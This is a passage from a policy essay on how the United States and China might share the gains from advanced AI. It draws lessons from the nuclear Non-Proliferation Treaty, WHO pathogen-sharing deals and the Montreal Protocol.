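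Balanced growth with hardware monitoring looks like the best place to start, because inspectors already partly understand its methods. Like any of the other arrangements, it would have to begin before either country could break away, because a country that already has the advantage would have no reason to adopt it.

### Deciding before anyone understands the choice

The most serious objection to an early deal is that it would set binding terms for a future no one yet understands. The US and Chinese governments would be under less pressure than the Russians who sold their vouchers, but they would know even less about what they were dividing. The resources might include the sun's energy or material from other star systems, and most of the people who would have to live with the division have not been born yet.

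Forethought distinguishes regret over losing a sound bet, such as insuring a house that never burns down, from regret over a mistake, such as selling a claim without understanding it. The seller would see the sale as a mistake however things turned out. Societies try to prevent such mistakes by forbidding children to marry or to sign long-term employment contracts, but nobody has similar authority over two great powers.

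Forethought proposes several safeguards, mostly for deals between individuals. Society could limit how much of their eventual claim on future resources people may commit, perhaps to 10 per cent. Deals could have expiry dates, or courts could cancel those that were clearly unwise when the parties made them. Courts already release people from contracts in extreme cases of duress, mistake or unfair terms. The parties could also agree that a future AI model may void their deal if it finds they reasoned badly.

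The cap would work surprisingly well between two countries. If each promised the other a tenth of whatever it ended up with, the winner would keep 9,000 units and the loser would get about 1,000. At even odds, each country would value this deal as much as a certain 3,000 units, compared with 100 for racing and 5,000 for an equal split. A stronger side would prefer the deal to racing until its chance of winning passed about 98 per cent, a higher threshold than for an equal split. Under logarithmic valuation, most of the benefit comes from not being left with almost nothing, so the two countries could secure that now and leave nine-tenths of future resources undecided.

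However, a capped deal is harder to enforce. Two countries with half the resources each can defend their shares, but a country with a tenth depends on the winner to keep handing over its share, so the cap moves the deal from power-sharing much closer to benefit-sharing.

Voiding rules have a different weakness between states. The country that has pulled ahead is most likely to conclude that it misjudged the original terms, and the two countries would have to agree on a judge, or on an AI model and the exact question to ask it. Expiry dates bring back the renewal problem. If Washington and Beijing wanted only one of these safeguards, a cap would be best, because they could apply it without relying on anyone's judgement.

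### Countries that are not in the race

Forethought says that such deals improve the prospects of everyone who signs and hurt nobody else. It also argues that a world with two powers would be better than one with a single power, because people could compare two systems and perhaps leave one for the other. That is probably right if the alternative is a single winner. But if two countries divide all 10,000 units, Brazil and Nigeria have no claim to any of them, and both great powers have a reason to defend the division against latecomers. Spain and Portugal similarly divided the newly reached lands outside Europe between themselves at Tordesillas in 1494.

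An early deal is morally appealing partly because nobody knows who will need it. Forethought compares this uncertainty, with reservations, to a thought experiment used by John Harsanyi and John Rawls, in which people choose the rules of a society without knowing their own place in it. The United States and China are in something like that position while the race is open. But Kenya already knows that it will not win, and in the example a country with no chance of winning has nothing to trade.

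The two powers could give other countries a share and still do far better than by racing. If they set aside a tenth of the total for the rest of the world, each would get 4,500 units instead of 5,000, still 45 times what racing is worth to it at even odds. They would need a reason to do this, such as wanting other countries to cooperate with a safety agreement.

### What the two governments discussed in 2026

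The United States and China talked about AI several times in 2026, but the public accounts contain no proposal to divide its gains. During Trump's visit to Beijing in May, the two countries agreed to hold a dialogue on AI. A Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson referred to distribution only in very general terms, saying that the two countries should help AI to serve the "common welfare of the international community", according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026).

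The first session of the US–China dialogue on AI took place in September as part of trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Later that month, during Xi's visit to Washington, the governments agreed to continue the dialogue and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) reports that the dialogue would cover "AI-related risks and benefits". The White House used almost the same words, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). Neither announcement explained what the discussion of benefits would include.

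Later descriptions focused on safety. In a speech on 10 November, the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected the two sides to compare ways of testing advanced models before release and of keeping humans in command. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) also reports that Trump was reluctant in September to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. When the presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, Xi called for coordination against AI's security risks and for AI to remain under human control. Trump suggested more cooperation in areas including farm products, energy and "super intelligence", his administration's name for AI (Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026)).

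The two governments have bargained over who gets the means to build AI. DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* notes that the United States had eased its export controls on some AI chips, including NVIDIA's H200, while China had suspended its controls on rare earths until November 2026. In mid-November the US Commerce Department tightened its restrictions again and extended them to chips in overseas data centres where Chinese companies rent computing power. China has tried before to connect this question of distribution to safety. At the first official AI talks, in Geneva in 2024, the Americans brought technical experts to discuss extreme risks, while the Chinese sent foreign policy experts who wanted the export controls lifted, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026).

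The Carnegie Endowment argues that Washington should reject any exchange of chips for safety commitments, as it did in 2024. Caution is reasonable because the United States could not recall the chips if China later broke its promises. But refusing leaves American negotiators with less to offer in return for Chinese restraint. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* treats the link to chip controls and China's access to American models as matters the two sides still have to settle.

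American officials also seem to think their country is well ahead. Bessent said in May that AI talks with China were possible because the United States was "in the lead" (CNBC, *U.S. can hold AI talks with China*, 2026). In November he said that China was probably many years behind in chips. The Heritage Foundation's *Xi Comes to Washington* advised Trump before the September summit not to give up lasting strategic advantages for temporary diplomatic gains. In Forethought's example, a confident leader can still benefit from a deal, but it will refuse an equal split if it thinks its chance of winning is above 92 per cent.

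Trump and Xi are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December. They have a "Board of Trade" to negotiate tariff cuts on about $30 billion of goods from each country, and they plan a similar board for investment. They have announced no equivalent for income from AI.

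## The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty: restraint now, benefits and disarmament later

In the 1960s the United States and the Soviet Union could not stop the spread of nuclear weapons by themselves, because any country with enough uranium and engineers might build a bomb. They needed other countries to agree not to build one, so they had to offer something in return. Under the 1968 Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), states without nuclear weapons renounced them immediately. In exchange, they were promised peaceful nuclear technology, and the states with nuclear weapons promised to negotiate on nuclear disarmament.

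### What each side owed

The treaty defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that exploded a nuclear device before 1967, which means the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), Britain, France and China. The *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, as published by the UN's disarmament office (UNODA), defines the obligations of all other parties much more exactly than those of these five.

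| Duty | Who owes it | Deadline | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not to make or acquire nuclear weapons (Article II) | Non-nuclear states | On joining | International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) |
| To accept inspection (Article III) | Non-nuclear states | Talks with the IAEA within 180 days of the treaty's start, or on joining if later; agreement in force within 18 months of the first talks | IAEA |
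| To share peaceful nuclear technology (Article IV) | All parties, especially those able to help | None | Nobody |
| To negotiate in good faith on disarmament (Article VI) | All parties | "At an early date" for ending the arms race, none for disarmament | Nobody |

Article VI requires negotiations but not results, so a government can negotiate for decades, keep its weapons and still say it has complied. The non-nuclear states cannot add a deadline on their own, because any amendment needs the approval of all five nuclear-weapon states.

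The drafters were more specific about one benefit, the peaceful use of nuclear explosions. In the 1960s engineers hoped to dig canals and harbours with them, and Article V entitled non-nuclear states to this service at a price that excluded research costs. *After the NPT's Indefinite Extension* (Rauf and Johnson, 1995) reports that by 1995 the parties agreed no benefits had materialised. A precise promise can be worthless if its drafters guess wrong about the technology, and anyone who writes AI benefits into a treaty today runs the same risk.

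### Technology and warheads

The IAEA delivers much of the technical help through a cooperation programme that trains specialists and supplies equipment, mostly for health and farming. According to the IAEA, the programme supported 151 countries and territories with €135.4 million in 2024, an average of about €0.9 million each. Of the agency's 177 members that year, 111 paid their full share of the programme's main fund and 50 paid nothing (IAEA figures). Payments to the fund nearly met the target in 2025, but the G-77 and China (2026), speaking for developing countries, complained that total new resources had fallen and that funding was still not "sufficient, assured and predictable".

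A radiotherapy machine matters a great deal to a country that has none, and these sums leave out commercial sales of reactors and fuel, which are probably worth more to the countries that buy them. But countries did not strictly have to renounce the bomb to get nuclear technology. In 1995 the parties agreed that new nuclear supplies should go only to countries that put all their nuclear material under inspection. *The NPT in 1995* (Kimball and Rydell, 2020) reports that after an American initiative in 2005, many suppliers ignored that rule for India, which has nuclear weapons and never joined the treaty.

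Warhead numbers have fallen further than the wording of Article VI would suggest. The United States had more than 31,000 in the late 1960s and has about 3,700 now, according to the chart site Voronoi. The Soviet arsenal kept growing after 1968, and the world total peaked at more than 70,000 in the mid-1980s (L'Orient Today's *Monitor sees concerning rise in deployed nuclear weapons* (2026)). By January 2026 the total had fallen by more than 80 per cent, to 12,187.

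However, the non-nuclear states had little to do with these cuts. Washington and Moscow made them mainly through treaties with each other and as the Cold War ended. The last of those treaties, New START, expired in February 2026 without a successor. About 9,745 warheads are now in military stockpiles and available for use, 141 more than a year earlier. SIPRI's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026) predicts that the world total will start rising again as countries deploy new warheads faster than they dismantle old ones.

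### The vote of 1995

The treaty did give the non-nuclear states one source of leverage. Twenty-five years after it came into force in 1970, a majority of members would decide whether to extend it indefinitely or for one or more fixed periods. They could not choose to end it outright, but they could keep it temporary by choosing a fixed period, so that the nuclear-weapon states would have to ask for another extension later.

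Expiry dates don't always help the weaker side. In a staged US–China deal, the country that had fallen behind would get worse terms at each renewal. The NPT's expiry date helped non-nuclear states because each member had one vote on extending the treaty, however many warheads it owned.

Rauf, who was in the Canadian delegation in 1995, and Johnson, who attended for a non-governmental group, describe three rival proposals. Canada wanted to make the treaty permanent without conditions. Mexico wanted to make it permanent with recommendations on disarmament attached. Eleven members of the Non-Aligned Movement, a large group of mostly developing countries, proposed 25-year terms that would renew automatically unless a majority decided otherwise. Canada's proposal needed 90 states for a majority and had 103 sponsors by 5 May, while the proposal for 25-year terms never had more than 14.

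The United States, Britain, France and Russia pressed other governments hard to make the treaty permanent. Rauf and Johnson think the four underestimated how many governments had already decided that the treaty served their own security, and that the lobbying irritated some of them. Non-nuclear states that feared a neighbour might build a bomb had little reason to risk losing the treaty that restrained that neighbour.

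The non-nuclear states' leverage was weaker than it looked, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose other countries' restraint is worth 80 to a non-nuclear state and real disarmament would add 20. If the state threatens to let the treaty lapse and is prepared to do it, it gains 20 if the nuclear-weapon states disarm and loses 80 if they don't. The threat is worth making only if the state thinks they are more than 80 per cent likely to disarm. A short extension would have been a less risky threat, but it would also have put less pressure on the nuclear-weapon states.

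Once a majority for permanence was certain, the dissatisfied states could still bargain over whether there would be a divisive vote. A treaty made permanent over the objections of a large minority would have had less authority. South Africa proposed a set of accompanying decisions, which Rauf and Johnson say most non-aligned leaders came to see as "the only hope of leverage". The decisions of the 1995 NPT Review and Extension Conference gave them several things:

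- The five-yearly review conferences would have more preparation and would set goals as well as look back.
- Negotiators would complete a treaty banning nuclear tests by 1996 and begin talks at once on ending the production of fissile material for weapons.
- The nuclear-weapon states would make "systematic and progressive efforts" to reduce their arsenals.
- Members would work towards a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction, which was the Arab states' minimum condition for going along.

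The nuclear-weapon states refused any timetable for disarmament itself. The promises that accompanied the legally binding extension were only politically binding, and breaking them would not make the treaty temporary again.

### After the treaty became permanent

China tested a nuclear weapon four days after the decision, and a month later France announced a new series of tests, according to the Acronym Institute's *ACRONYM Report No.7* (1995). Both described the tests as a last round before a ban. The test-ban treaty was the only promise in the package with a specific date. Negotiators finished it in 1996, but thirty years later it has still not entered into force. Neither a treaty on fissile material nor the Middle East zone exists.

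For a time the stronger reviews produced more detailed promises. Members agreed on 13 practical steps towards disarmament in 2000 and 22 actions in 2010. The next three conferences, in 2015, 2022 and 2026, ended without an agreed document.

The immediate disputes were mostly about particular regions. In 2015 the United States objected to a plan for a conference on the Middle East zone, and in 2022 Russia objected to references to its occupation of a Ukrainian nuclear plant. In May 2026 the American delegation insisted on a sentence saying that Iran could never seek nuclear weapons. Iran rejected it and wanted the document to condemn the American and Israeli attacks on its inspected nuclear facilities. *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper* (Goodman, 2026) concludes that these conferences should not focus on regional issues.

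But settling the dispute over Iran would not have brought the non-nuclear states much closer to disarmament. *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026) reports that the five nuclear-weapon states, which disagreed about nearly everything else, worked together to remove specific commitments from the draft. The removed text included the principle that "indefinite extension does not imply indefinite possession", according to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026). The final draft called only for "constructive dialogue" that could help later arms control. The next review is in 2031.

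### Why members stayed

Critics of deferral can read this history as a warning that the powerful neglect vague promises once the other side has permanently committed to restraint. The weakening of the language since 2010 supports this reading, but the timing of the warhead cuts does not. Arsenals grew through the first half of the treaty's fixed term, when the non-nuclear states had yet to vote on extending it. They began shrinking later in the term and continued to shrink after the vote, and the United States and Russia agreed to further limits in treaties that took effect in 2003 and 2011.

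The approaching 1995 deadline for deciding whether to extend the treaty may have encouraged steps toward disarmament. By early that year, four of the five nuclear-weapon states had paused testing, and talks on a test ban were progressing. Kimball and Rydell think such steps probably made the extension easier. The end of the Cold War would have brought some of them anyway, so it is hard to say how much the deadline contributed. The disarmament promises seem to have been weak from the start, and the indefinite extension meant that non-nuclear states could no longer expect another date when the nuclear-weapon states would need something from them.

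Supporters of deferral can point out that the treaty has lasted 56 years with its fairness terms largely unmet. It had 178 parties at the 1995 conference and has 191 now. Nine countries have nuclear weapons, including India, Pakistan and Israel, which never joined. According to Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, North Korea announced its withdrawal, but the United Nations does not recognise it. Finke argues that governments accepted unprecedented inspections because they strongly believed nuclear war was an unacceptable danger.

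The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran shows how a state's restraint can weaken when the benefits it was promised in return are withdrawn. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) includes the deal in its case studies of security agreements for people designing AI treaties. Iran accepted tighter limits and inspections in return for relief from sanctions. The United States left the deal in 2018 and restored its sanctions. Iran complied for a while, then reduced its compliance as the sanctions intensified. Iran had accepted the extra limits mainly for the sanctions relief, whereas an ordinary NPT member gains from its neighbours' restraint whether or not the United States disarms.

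The value of mutual restraint therefore explains the NPT's survival better than the promises do. Alliances helped too, since countries such as Japan and Germany rely on American nuclear weapons for protection. But unmet promises can weaken a treaty even when states don't leave it, because dissatisfied members can resist attempts to tighten it. The G-77 and China oppose making nuclear security a condition of technical help. They also objected to an "integrated" approach to safety, security and inspection in the design of new reactors, and the IAEA has since stopped using that term in its safety and security reports. These governments may have other reasons, such as cost, but they also say that security rules should not hold back the technology they were promised.

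Members' past loyalty to the treaty does not guarantee that they will stay. After the 2026 conference, Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, warned the nuclear-weapon states that they were wrong to assume others would keep their commitments regardless. SIPRI sees signs that nuclear weapons are becoming more important in the defence plans of several states that do not have their own.

### What carries over to AI

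One lesson Wasil and colleagues draw for AI is that verification is essential. Their clearest evidence is the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no inspections. The Soviet Union joined it and still employed more than 50,000 people in a secret weapons programme, which came to light only when scientists defected. They apply the lesson to safety rules, but it also applies to commitments to share benefits. A treaty that requires inspectors to count one country's chips can also require auditors to check whether another country has paid what it owes.

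Wasil and colleagues also say that agreements use benefit-sharing to encourage countries to join, and give the IAEA's technical help as an example, but they do not test whether that help changed any government's decision. Help averaging less than €1 million a year seems far too little to sway a country that seriously wanted a bomb, though it may have made membership easier to defend at home.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) is one model for how an AI agency might divide power. Its board has 35 members, and 13 of the seats go to countries with advanced nuclear technology. The agency can report violations, but punishing them is up to the UN Security Council, where the five nuclear-weapon states each have a veto. An AI treaty that copied this arrangement would leave enforcement to the countries that owe the most benefits to others.

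Several draft AI treaties borrow from nuclear agreements, and an expiry date is one of the easier features to copy. Finke points out that everyone can tell when a fixed term has ended, but that companies might prepare to race as the date approached and would lobby governments over renewal. An expiry date gives countries without frontier AI leverage only if renewal needs their votes and they could accept losing the agreement.

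The comparison is weakest on economics. Nuclear weapons do not make their owner's economy grow, and Germany and Japan became rich without them. Non-nuclear states also kept their trade and their armies, and some could still build a bomb later, since a member can withdraw with three months' notice. A country that renounced frontier AI could lose more each year if the leaders' economies kept pulling ahead, and would find it harder and harder to catch up if it later left the agreement.

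Countries without frontier AI may also fear the United States and China more than they fear their neighbours. A treaty that restrained everyone except those two would give the other countries little of the mutual protection that has held the NPT together, so they would have more reason to leave if the promised benefits never came. The NPT's long life is therefore better evidence for deferring benefits in an AI agreement that also restrains the United States and China.

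## Flu viruses and the Pandemic Agreement: withholding cooperation until benefits are settled

The non-nuclear states gave up the bomb first and then waited for the benefits they had been promised. In health diplomacy, developing countries have tried to settle the benefits before they cooperate. Indonesia stopped sending bird flu viruses to the World Health Organization (WHO) and asked for better access to vaccines before it would resume. A large group of countries is now holding back a pandemic treaty for a similar reason. In both cases the danger could reach everyone, as it could with AI, and the less powerful countries had something the others needed.

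### Indonesia's refusal

Flu viruses keep changing, so vaccine makers need recent samples. For about 50 years, countries gave their samples to a network of laboratories coordinated by WHO and asked for nothing in return. Drug companies in rich countries could use the viruses for free and patent what they made from them.

Towards the end of 2006, Indonesia stopped sharing its samples of H5N1, a deadly bird flu, under this arrangement. Fidler (2008) gives two reasons in *Influenza Virus Samples, International Law, and Global Health Diplomacy*. An Australian company had developed a vaccine from an H5N1 strain that Indonesia had given to WHO, and WHO acknowledged that patent applications had been made on modified versions of shared viruses without the consent of the countries that supplied them. The virologist Malik Peiris says in *One world, one health* that the vaccine was too expensive for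 Indonesia to buy.

The samples gave Indonesia leverage because H5N1 had hit it harder than most countries, and nobody else could supply the strains circulating there. Indonesia also had no clear duty to share them. Countries shared samples with the network by custom, and the international health rules then in force did not cover flu. New rules that took effect in June 2007 require countries to send WHO "public health information", but lawyers disagreed about whether that includes virus samples.

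Indonesia claimed the viruses as its sovereign property, borrowing the idea from the Convention on Biological Diversity. Fidler finds the comparison weak because the convention protects plants and animals that a country has looked after, whereas H5N1 was an invader that everyone wanted to get rid of. But the legal merits made little difference, because Indonesia had the samples and anyone who needed them had to bargain with it.

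The United States told WHO's member states in May 2007 that withholding the viruses "greatly threatens global public health". *Sharing H5N1 Viruses to Stop a Global Influenza Pandemic*, published later that year, called the refusal "distressing and potentially dangerous". I think the criticism was fair, because without the Indonesian strains, laboratories were less able to notice if H5N1 began to spread easily between people, and could not keep their tests and vaccines up to date. Indonesians would probably have been among the first to suffer in a pandemic. No H5N1 pandemic followed, so nobody can say how much the refusal added to the risk.

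Fidler distinguishes between using virus samples to assess a threat and using them to make products. Indonesia might have allowed the first while bargaining over the second. At the time, though, companies could get any virus that entered the network, so Indonesia would have needed new rules before it could safely share samples for assessment alone.

The first offers did not end the dispute. In March 2007 the United States and Japan agreed to give a total of $18 million to six developing countries, including Indonesia, to help them make and stockpile vaccines. In May the World Health Assembly, the annual meeting of WHO's members, passed a nonbinding resolution that mostly asked WHO's director-general to work on the problem, for instance by setting up a vaccine stockpile and drafting new terms for sharing viruses. Talks in Singapore in July failed, and in September Indonesia sent samples from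 two fatal cases in Bali without giving up its position.

Still, experts had warned for years that poor countries would get little vaccine in a pandemic, and only Indonesia's refusal made governments negotiate about it. Peter Horby, another scientist interviewed in *One world, one health*, thinks the refusal did some good for this reason.

### What the 2011 framework secured

The negotiations took four more years. *Attitudes towards transfers of human tissue samples across borders* describes the deadlock in 2009. Developing countries wanted the standard contract for transferring samples to specify benefits and deal with patents, and developed countries wanted neither. A flu pandemic, caused by a different virus, began that year. According to Peiris, WHO managed to send some vaccines and antiviral drugs to developing countries, but not enough for everybody.

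In May 2011 WHO's members adopted the Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Framework. Countries still share flu viruses through WHO's network, but a company outside the network must now sign a contract with WHO to receive them. A vaccine maker typically promises a percentage of the vaccine it produces in the next flu pandemic, some of it free and some at an affordable price. Companies that use the network also make yearly payments.

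By 2026 WHO had signed more than 100 of these contracts, according to its *15 years of PIP implementation*. They secure about 11 per cent of future pandemic vaccine production, along with up to 5 million courses of antiviral drugs and 250,000 diagnostic kits. Together the companies pay $28 million a year (WHO's *PIP Framework Partnership Contribution*). Their payments have raised $350 million so far and funded better laboratories, surveillance and planning in 86 countries.

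These are modest gains. WHO could count on 110 million of every billion doses, enough to give one dose to about 1.3 per cent of the world's people. Spread over 86 countries, $28 million a year is about $326,000 each. But before 2007 developing countries had shared their viruses with no guaranteed benefit in return, and Anne Huvos, who runs the framework's secretariat, calls the framework the only functioning global system of its kind in public health (Huvos, in *Message From the Head of the Pip Framework Secretariat, Anne Huvos*).

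WHO's *Pandemic influenza preparedness framework* covers only flu viruses that could cause a human pandemic, not seasonal flu. COVID-19 is caused by a coronavirus, so the framework gave nobody a claim to a COVID-19 vaccine.

The vaccine contracts also have a commitment problem, since countries hand over viruses now and companies deliver during some future pandemic. Even if a company wants to honour its contract, its own government could ban exports until that country's citizens have had their doses. No flu pandemic has tested the contracts since 2011. The promise is more believable than it would be in a one-off exchange, because the viruses keep changing and companies will need new samples afterwards. Germany's well-organised workers had the same advantage in Acemoglu and Robinson's account. But a government in the middle of a pandemic may care more about next month's doses than about samples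 it will need in five years.

### A treaty that nobody can sign yet

After COVID-19, governments set out to write a treaty that would cover other diseases as well. They negotiated for three years, and the World Health Assembly adopted the WHO Pandemic Agreement on 20 May 2025. To reach agreement, the negotiators postponed the hardest part, an annex on *pathogen access and benefit-sharing* (PABS). The annex is meant to settle how countries share dangerous viruses and bacteria, and what they receive in return.

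The main text (WHO, 2025) already sets some of the terms. In a pandemic emergency, each participating manufacturer would give WHO rapid access to a target of 20 per cent of the vaccines, treatments and tests it was producing, at least half of that as a donation and the rest at affordable prices. However, the text leaves the definition of "participating manufacturer" to the annex, so no company owes anything yet.

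Developing countries could accept this delay because the main text protects them. Under Article 31, no country can sign the agreement until the assembly has adopted the annex. Article 12 requires all parts of the sharing system to start at the same time, so countries would not have to hand over pathogens while the vaccine contracts were still being drafted. It also lets countries keep their national laws on access to pathogens until the whole system is running.

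The first of these matters most because of the rules for adding annexes later. Once the agreement is in force, a new annex normally needs at least three-quarters of the votes if the parties can't reach consensus, and it binds only those that accept it. If the agreement had taken effect without the PABS annex, the countries where most vaccine makers are based could have kept the parts they liked and never accepted the annex. Instead, they have to agree on the annex to get the agreement.

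Developing countries have enough votes to use this veto. WHO's constitution requires a two-thirds majority to adopt a treaty, and more than 80 states, well over a third of the members, have backed one set of draft benefit-sharing contracts. In practice, the negotiators seek consensus, and outvoting the European Union would be of limited use to countries that want European vaccines. The United States, home to several of the largest vaccine makers, left WHO in January 2026, though American companies could still sign contracts with WHO.

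The annex was due in May 2026. On 1 May, after six rounds of talks, the negotiators agreed they needed more time (WHO, 2026), and on 22 May the assembly gave them until May 2027, or until a special session if they finished sooner. The ninth round ended on 13 November without agreement. The Brazilian co-chair reported considerable progress on both access and benefits, according to News.at's *WHO meldet Fortschritte bei Verhandlungen über Pandemie-Abkommen* (2026), and further rounds are planned for January, February and March. As of early December 2026, the agreement is therefore still closed for signature. After it opens, 60 countries must ratify it before it takes effect, which Health Policy Watch's *The pandemic agreement is adopted* says could take years.

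### What each side wants

The two main proposals, one from the Africa Group and one from the European Union, came out in July 2026. Buder (2026), in *PABS Annex to the WHO Pandemic Agreement*, compares them for the Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung, a German political foundation. Both proposals would use a network of laboratories coordinated by WHO, legally binding contracts, and a permanent identifier for each sample to trace where it came from and who had used it. They differ mainly on who controls access.

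| Question | Africa Group's "federated" model | European Union's "hybrid" model |
|---|---|---|
| Who holds samples and data? | National and regional institutions | Existing laboratories and databases, under common rules |
| When do users take on obligations? | Before they get access | Depends on the user and the purpose |
| Can countries share outside the system? | The group objects to parallel channels | Yes, on terms agreed with the recipient |

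The Africa Group treats a genetic sequence the same as a physical sample. This matters because a company may not need the sample. Companies designed the first COVID-19 vaccines from a sequence that scientists in China posted online in January 2020. If companies can download sequences without signing anything, a country that controls only the samples has much less to bargain with.

The European Union and other industrialised countries argue that requiring full obligations at the start, even from a university laboratory that wants to compare two viruses and may never sell anything, would slow research and burden small companies. It might also encourage researchers to get their data elsewhere. The 80 or so states that proposed standard contracts in December 2025 want enforceable duties from the start. In May 2026 the assembly told the negotiators to work on legally binding contracts, which makes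 it harder to leave benefit-sharing voluntary.

Countries also disagree about smaller emergencies. Ramakrishnan (2026), in *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations*, reports that some developed countries want access to pathogens that could cause a serious outbreak short of a pandemic, but will not promise vaccines or drugs at that stage. Ramakrishnan writes for Third World Network, an advocacy group that sides with developing countries, so the developed countries might describe their position differently. Many developed countries also want each country to notify WHO within 24 hours of identifying a dangerous pathogen. Other countries want to assess the risk first, since the pathogen might come from a remote animal population and not yet threaten anyone.

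Developing countries insist on linking access to pathogens with the sharing of benefits because they expect to lose their leverage once they hand the pathogens over. At the opening of the November talks, Algeria, speaking for the Africa Group, called the two "inseparable pillars" and warned against a system of "access by design and benefit by convenience". Indonesia, which now speaks for a group of 33 states including Brazil, China and India, said no country wants its pandemic response to depend on charity (Cullinan (2026), in *Seasoned French Diplomat Returns To Lead Pandemic Annex Talks*).

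### Is a virus good leverage?

Love (2026), in *WHO PABS Annex Negotiations*, a briefing from the group Knowledge Ecology International, argues that developing countries are relying on the wrong source of leverage. A pathogen often has more than one source, and it is hard to prove that a company used a particular sample. *Application of the Nagoya Protocol to veterinary pathogens* recounts how Brazilian law held up the transfer of Zika virus samples to other countries in 2016. The negotiations became pointless once the virus reached Puerto Rico, where American government scientists could collect it. This kind of leverage may last only until the disease spreads, so it may be gone by the time there is a pandemic.

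Pakistan answered the objection in November by saying that "availability somewhere" is not the same as quick, lawful and traceable access. This is a reasonable point about the first weeks of an outbreak, when only one country may have the virus and every week matters, but it is less convincing about the following months, when companies are producing the vaccines that everyone wants. It therefore makes sense for developing countries to agree before an outbreak what they will get in return for early access, as they would under the annex.

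Love would instead make sharing benefits a condition of governments authorising and buying the products. No company can avoid that step, and nobody would have to trace sequences. But the governments with the most power over vaccine makers are those with large, rich markets. If Kenya refused to authorise a vaccine, Kenyans would go without it and the company would lose only a few sales. So Love's method would work only if rich countries agreed to impose this condition on their own companies, and developing countries would still need something to offer in return. Their signatures on a pandemic treaty might be part of that offer.

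### Has the link delayed safety?

Some safety work went ahead without the annex. In 2024 WHO's members amended the International Health Regulations, the rules on how countries detect and report outbreaks, and most of the amendments took effect for nearly all countries on 19 September 2025. They added a higher level of alarm, the "pandemic emergency". Countries are bound unless they opt out, as the United States did, so the amendments did not have to wait for 60 ratifications. They also contain promises to help poorer countries get medical products and money, but set no fixed shares. Supporters of deferral can fairly cite this as a case where governments improved a warning system and left the main question about sharing benefits for later.

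The rest of the Pandemic Agreement, including its rules on prevention, research, local vaccine production and a global supply network, is on hold until countries agree on the annex. The delay does real harm, but the harm is easy to exaggerate because many of the agreement's provisions are weak. For example, countries are to "promote" the transfer of technology on terms that both sides accept, and the body that reviews their performance can make only non-binding recommendations.

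Without the link between pathogen sharing and benefits, the realistic alternative was a weaker treaty in 2025. One developing-country delegate told Third World Network in September that if developed countries kept refusing access contracts and early benefits, "we will not be able to take obligations to share". If that view is typical, a treaty without benefits would also have had no firm duty to share pathogens, which is probably the part that does most for everyone's safety. The 50 years of free virus sharing before Indonesia's refusal suggest that vaccine shares would not have followed on their own.

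Even if developing countries would have signed a full safety treaty without the annex, the delay could be worth it. The earlier rule for when bundling is worthwhile compares chances of agreement and leaves out time, so here is a rough calculation with time included. Suppose that the rest of the agreement is worth S in each year it is in force, the annex is worth an extra B a year, and governments care about the next 30 years. Without the link, the agreement starts at once and is worth 30S. With it, the agreement starts two years late and is worth

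28 × (S + B)

The link is worthwhile if B is more than one-fourteenth of S, which is a low threshold for a guaranteed share of the world's vaccines. If the link also brings a one-in-five chance that the agreement never takes effect, its value falls to 22.4 × (S + B), and B has to be more than about a third of S. On these numbers, developing countries should worry much more about the talks collapsing than about the talks lasting another year. In September 2026, one of the main text's negotiators was already warning about losing momentum (Health Policy Watch, *Pandemic Agreement Negotiator Warns Against Losing Momentum*, 2026).

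Linking is much harder to justify when time is short. The risk of a pandemic is spread over the next 30 years, so a two-year delay exposes the world to only a small part of it. If an AI safety agreement mattered only for the next three years, the same delay would leave it one year to work. Linking would then be worthwhile only if the benefits were worth more than twice as much as the safety provisions. People who expect dangerous AI very soon therefore have a good reason to reject linking, even if they think Indonesia was right to use it.

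Negotiators could try to avoid the harm from delay by applying the safety rules while they argued about the annex. The 2025 resolution does a little of this by urging countries to follow the relevant parts of the Pandemic Agreement voluntarily if a pandemic arrives before the agreement takes effect. With AI, the leading countries might observe limits on training from the first day and leave the treaty unsigned until they had settled what everyone else would get. But the better those interim rules worked, the less the leading countries would need the final signatures, and the weaker the other countries' veto would become. A time limit on the interim rules would preserve some of the other countries' leverage, if they were willing to let the rules lapse.

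## Ozone and the deep seabed: two treaties that tied money to cooperation

Unlike the Pandemic Agreement, the Montreal Protocol of 1987 took effect before governments had settled who would help poorer countries pay for it. Its members began to cut the chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, and in 1990 they created a fund to help poorer countries do the same, largely because China and India would not join without one. For the deep seabed, governments agreed in 1982 how to share the income from mining before anyone could mine at a profit, and there is still no income to share.

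### Why China and India stayed out

The main ozone-destroying chemicals were chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), cheap and stable compounds that manufacturers used in refrigerators, air conditioners, spray cans and foam. The 1987 protocol required industrial countries to halve their use of the main CFCs by 1999. Developing countries that used less than 0.3 kilograms per person could wait ten years longer.

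China and India had done little to cause the damage, and their governments had more urgent uses for money, such as food and clean water. Refrigerators were only just becoming affordable for their people. Both governments also thought the rules were unfair. India's delegate said at a meeting in London in June 1990 that the original text discriminated against developing countries, according to the UN Environment Programme's *Report of the 2nd Meeting of the Parties to the Montreal Protocol* (1990). Another delegate complained that developing countries had to stay 70 per cent below the level of developed ones.

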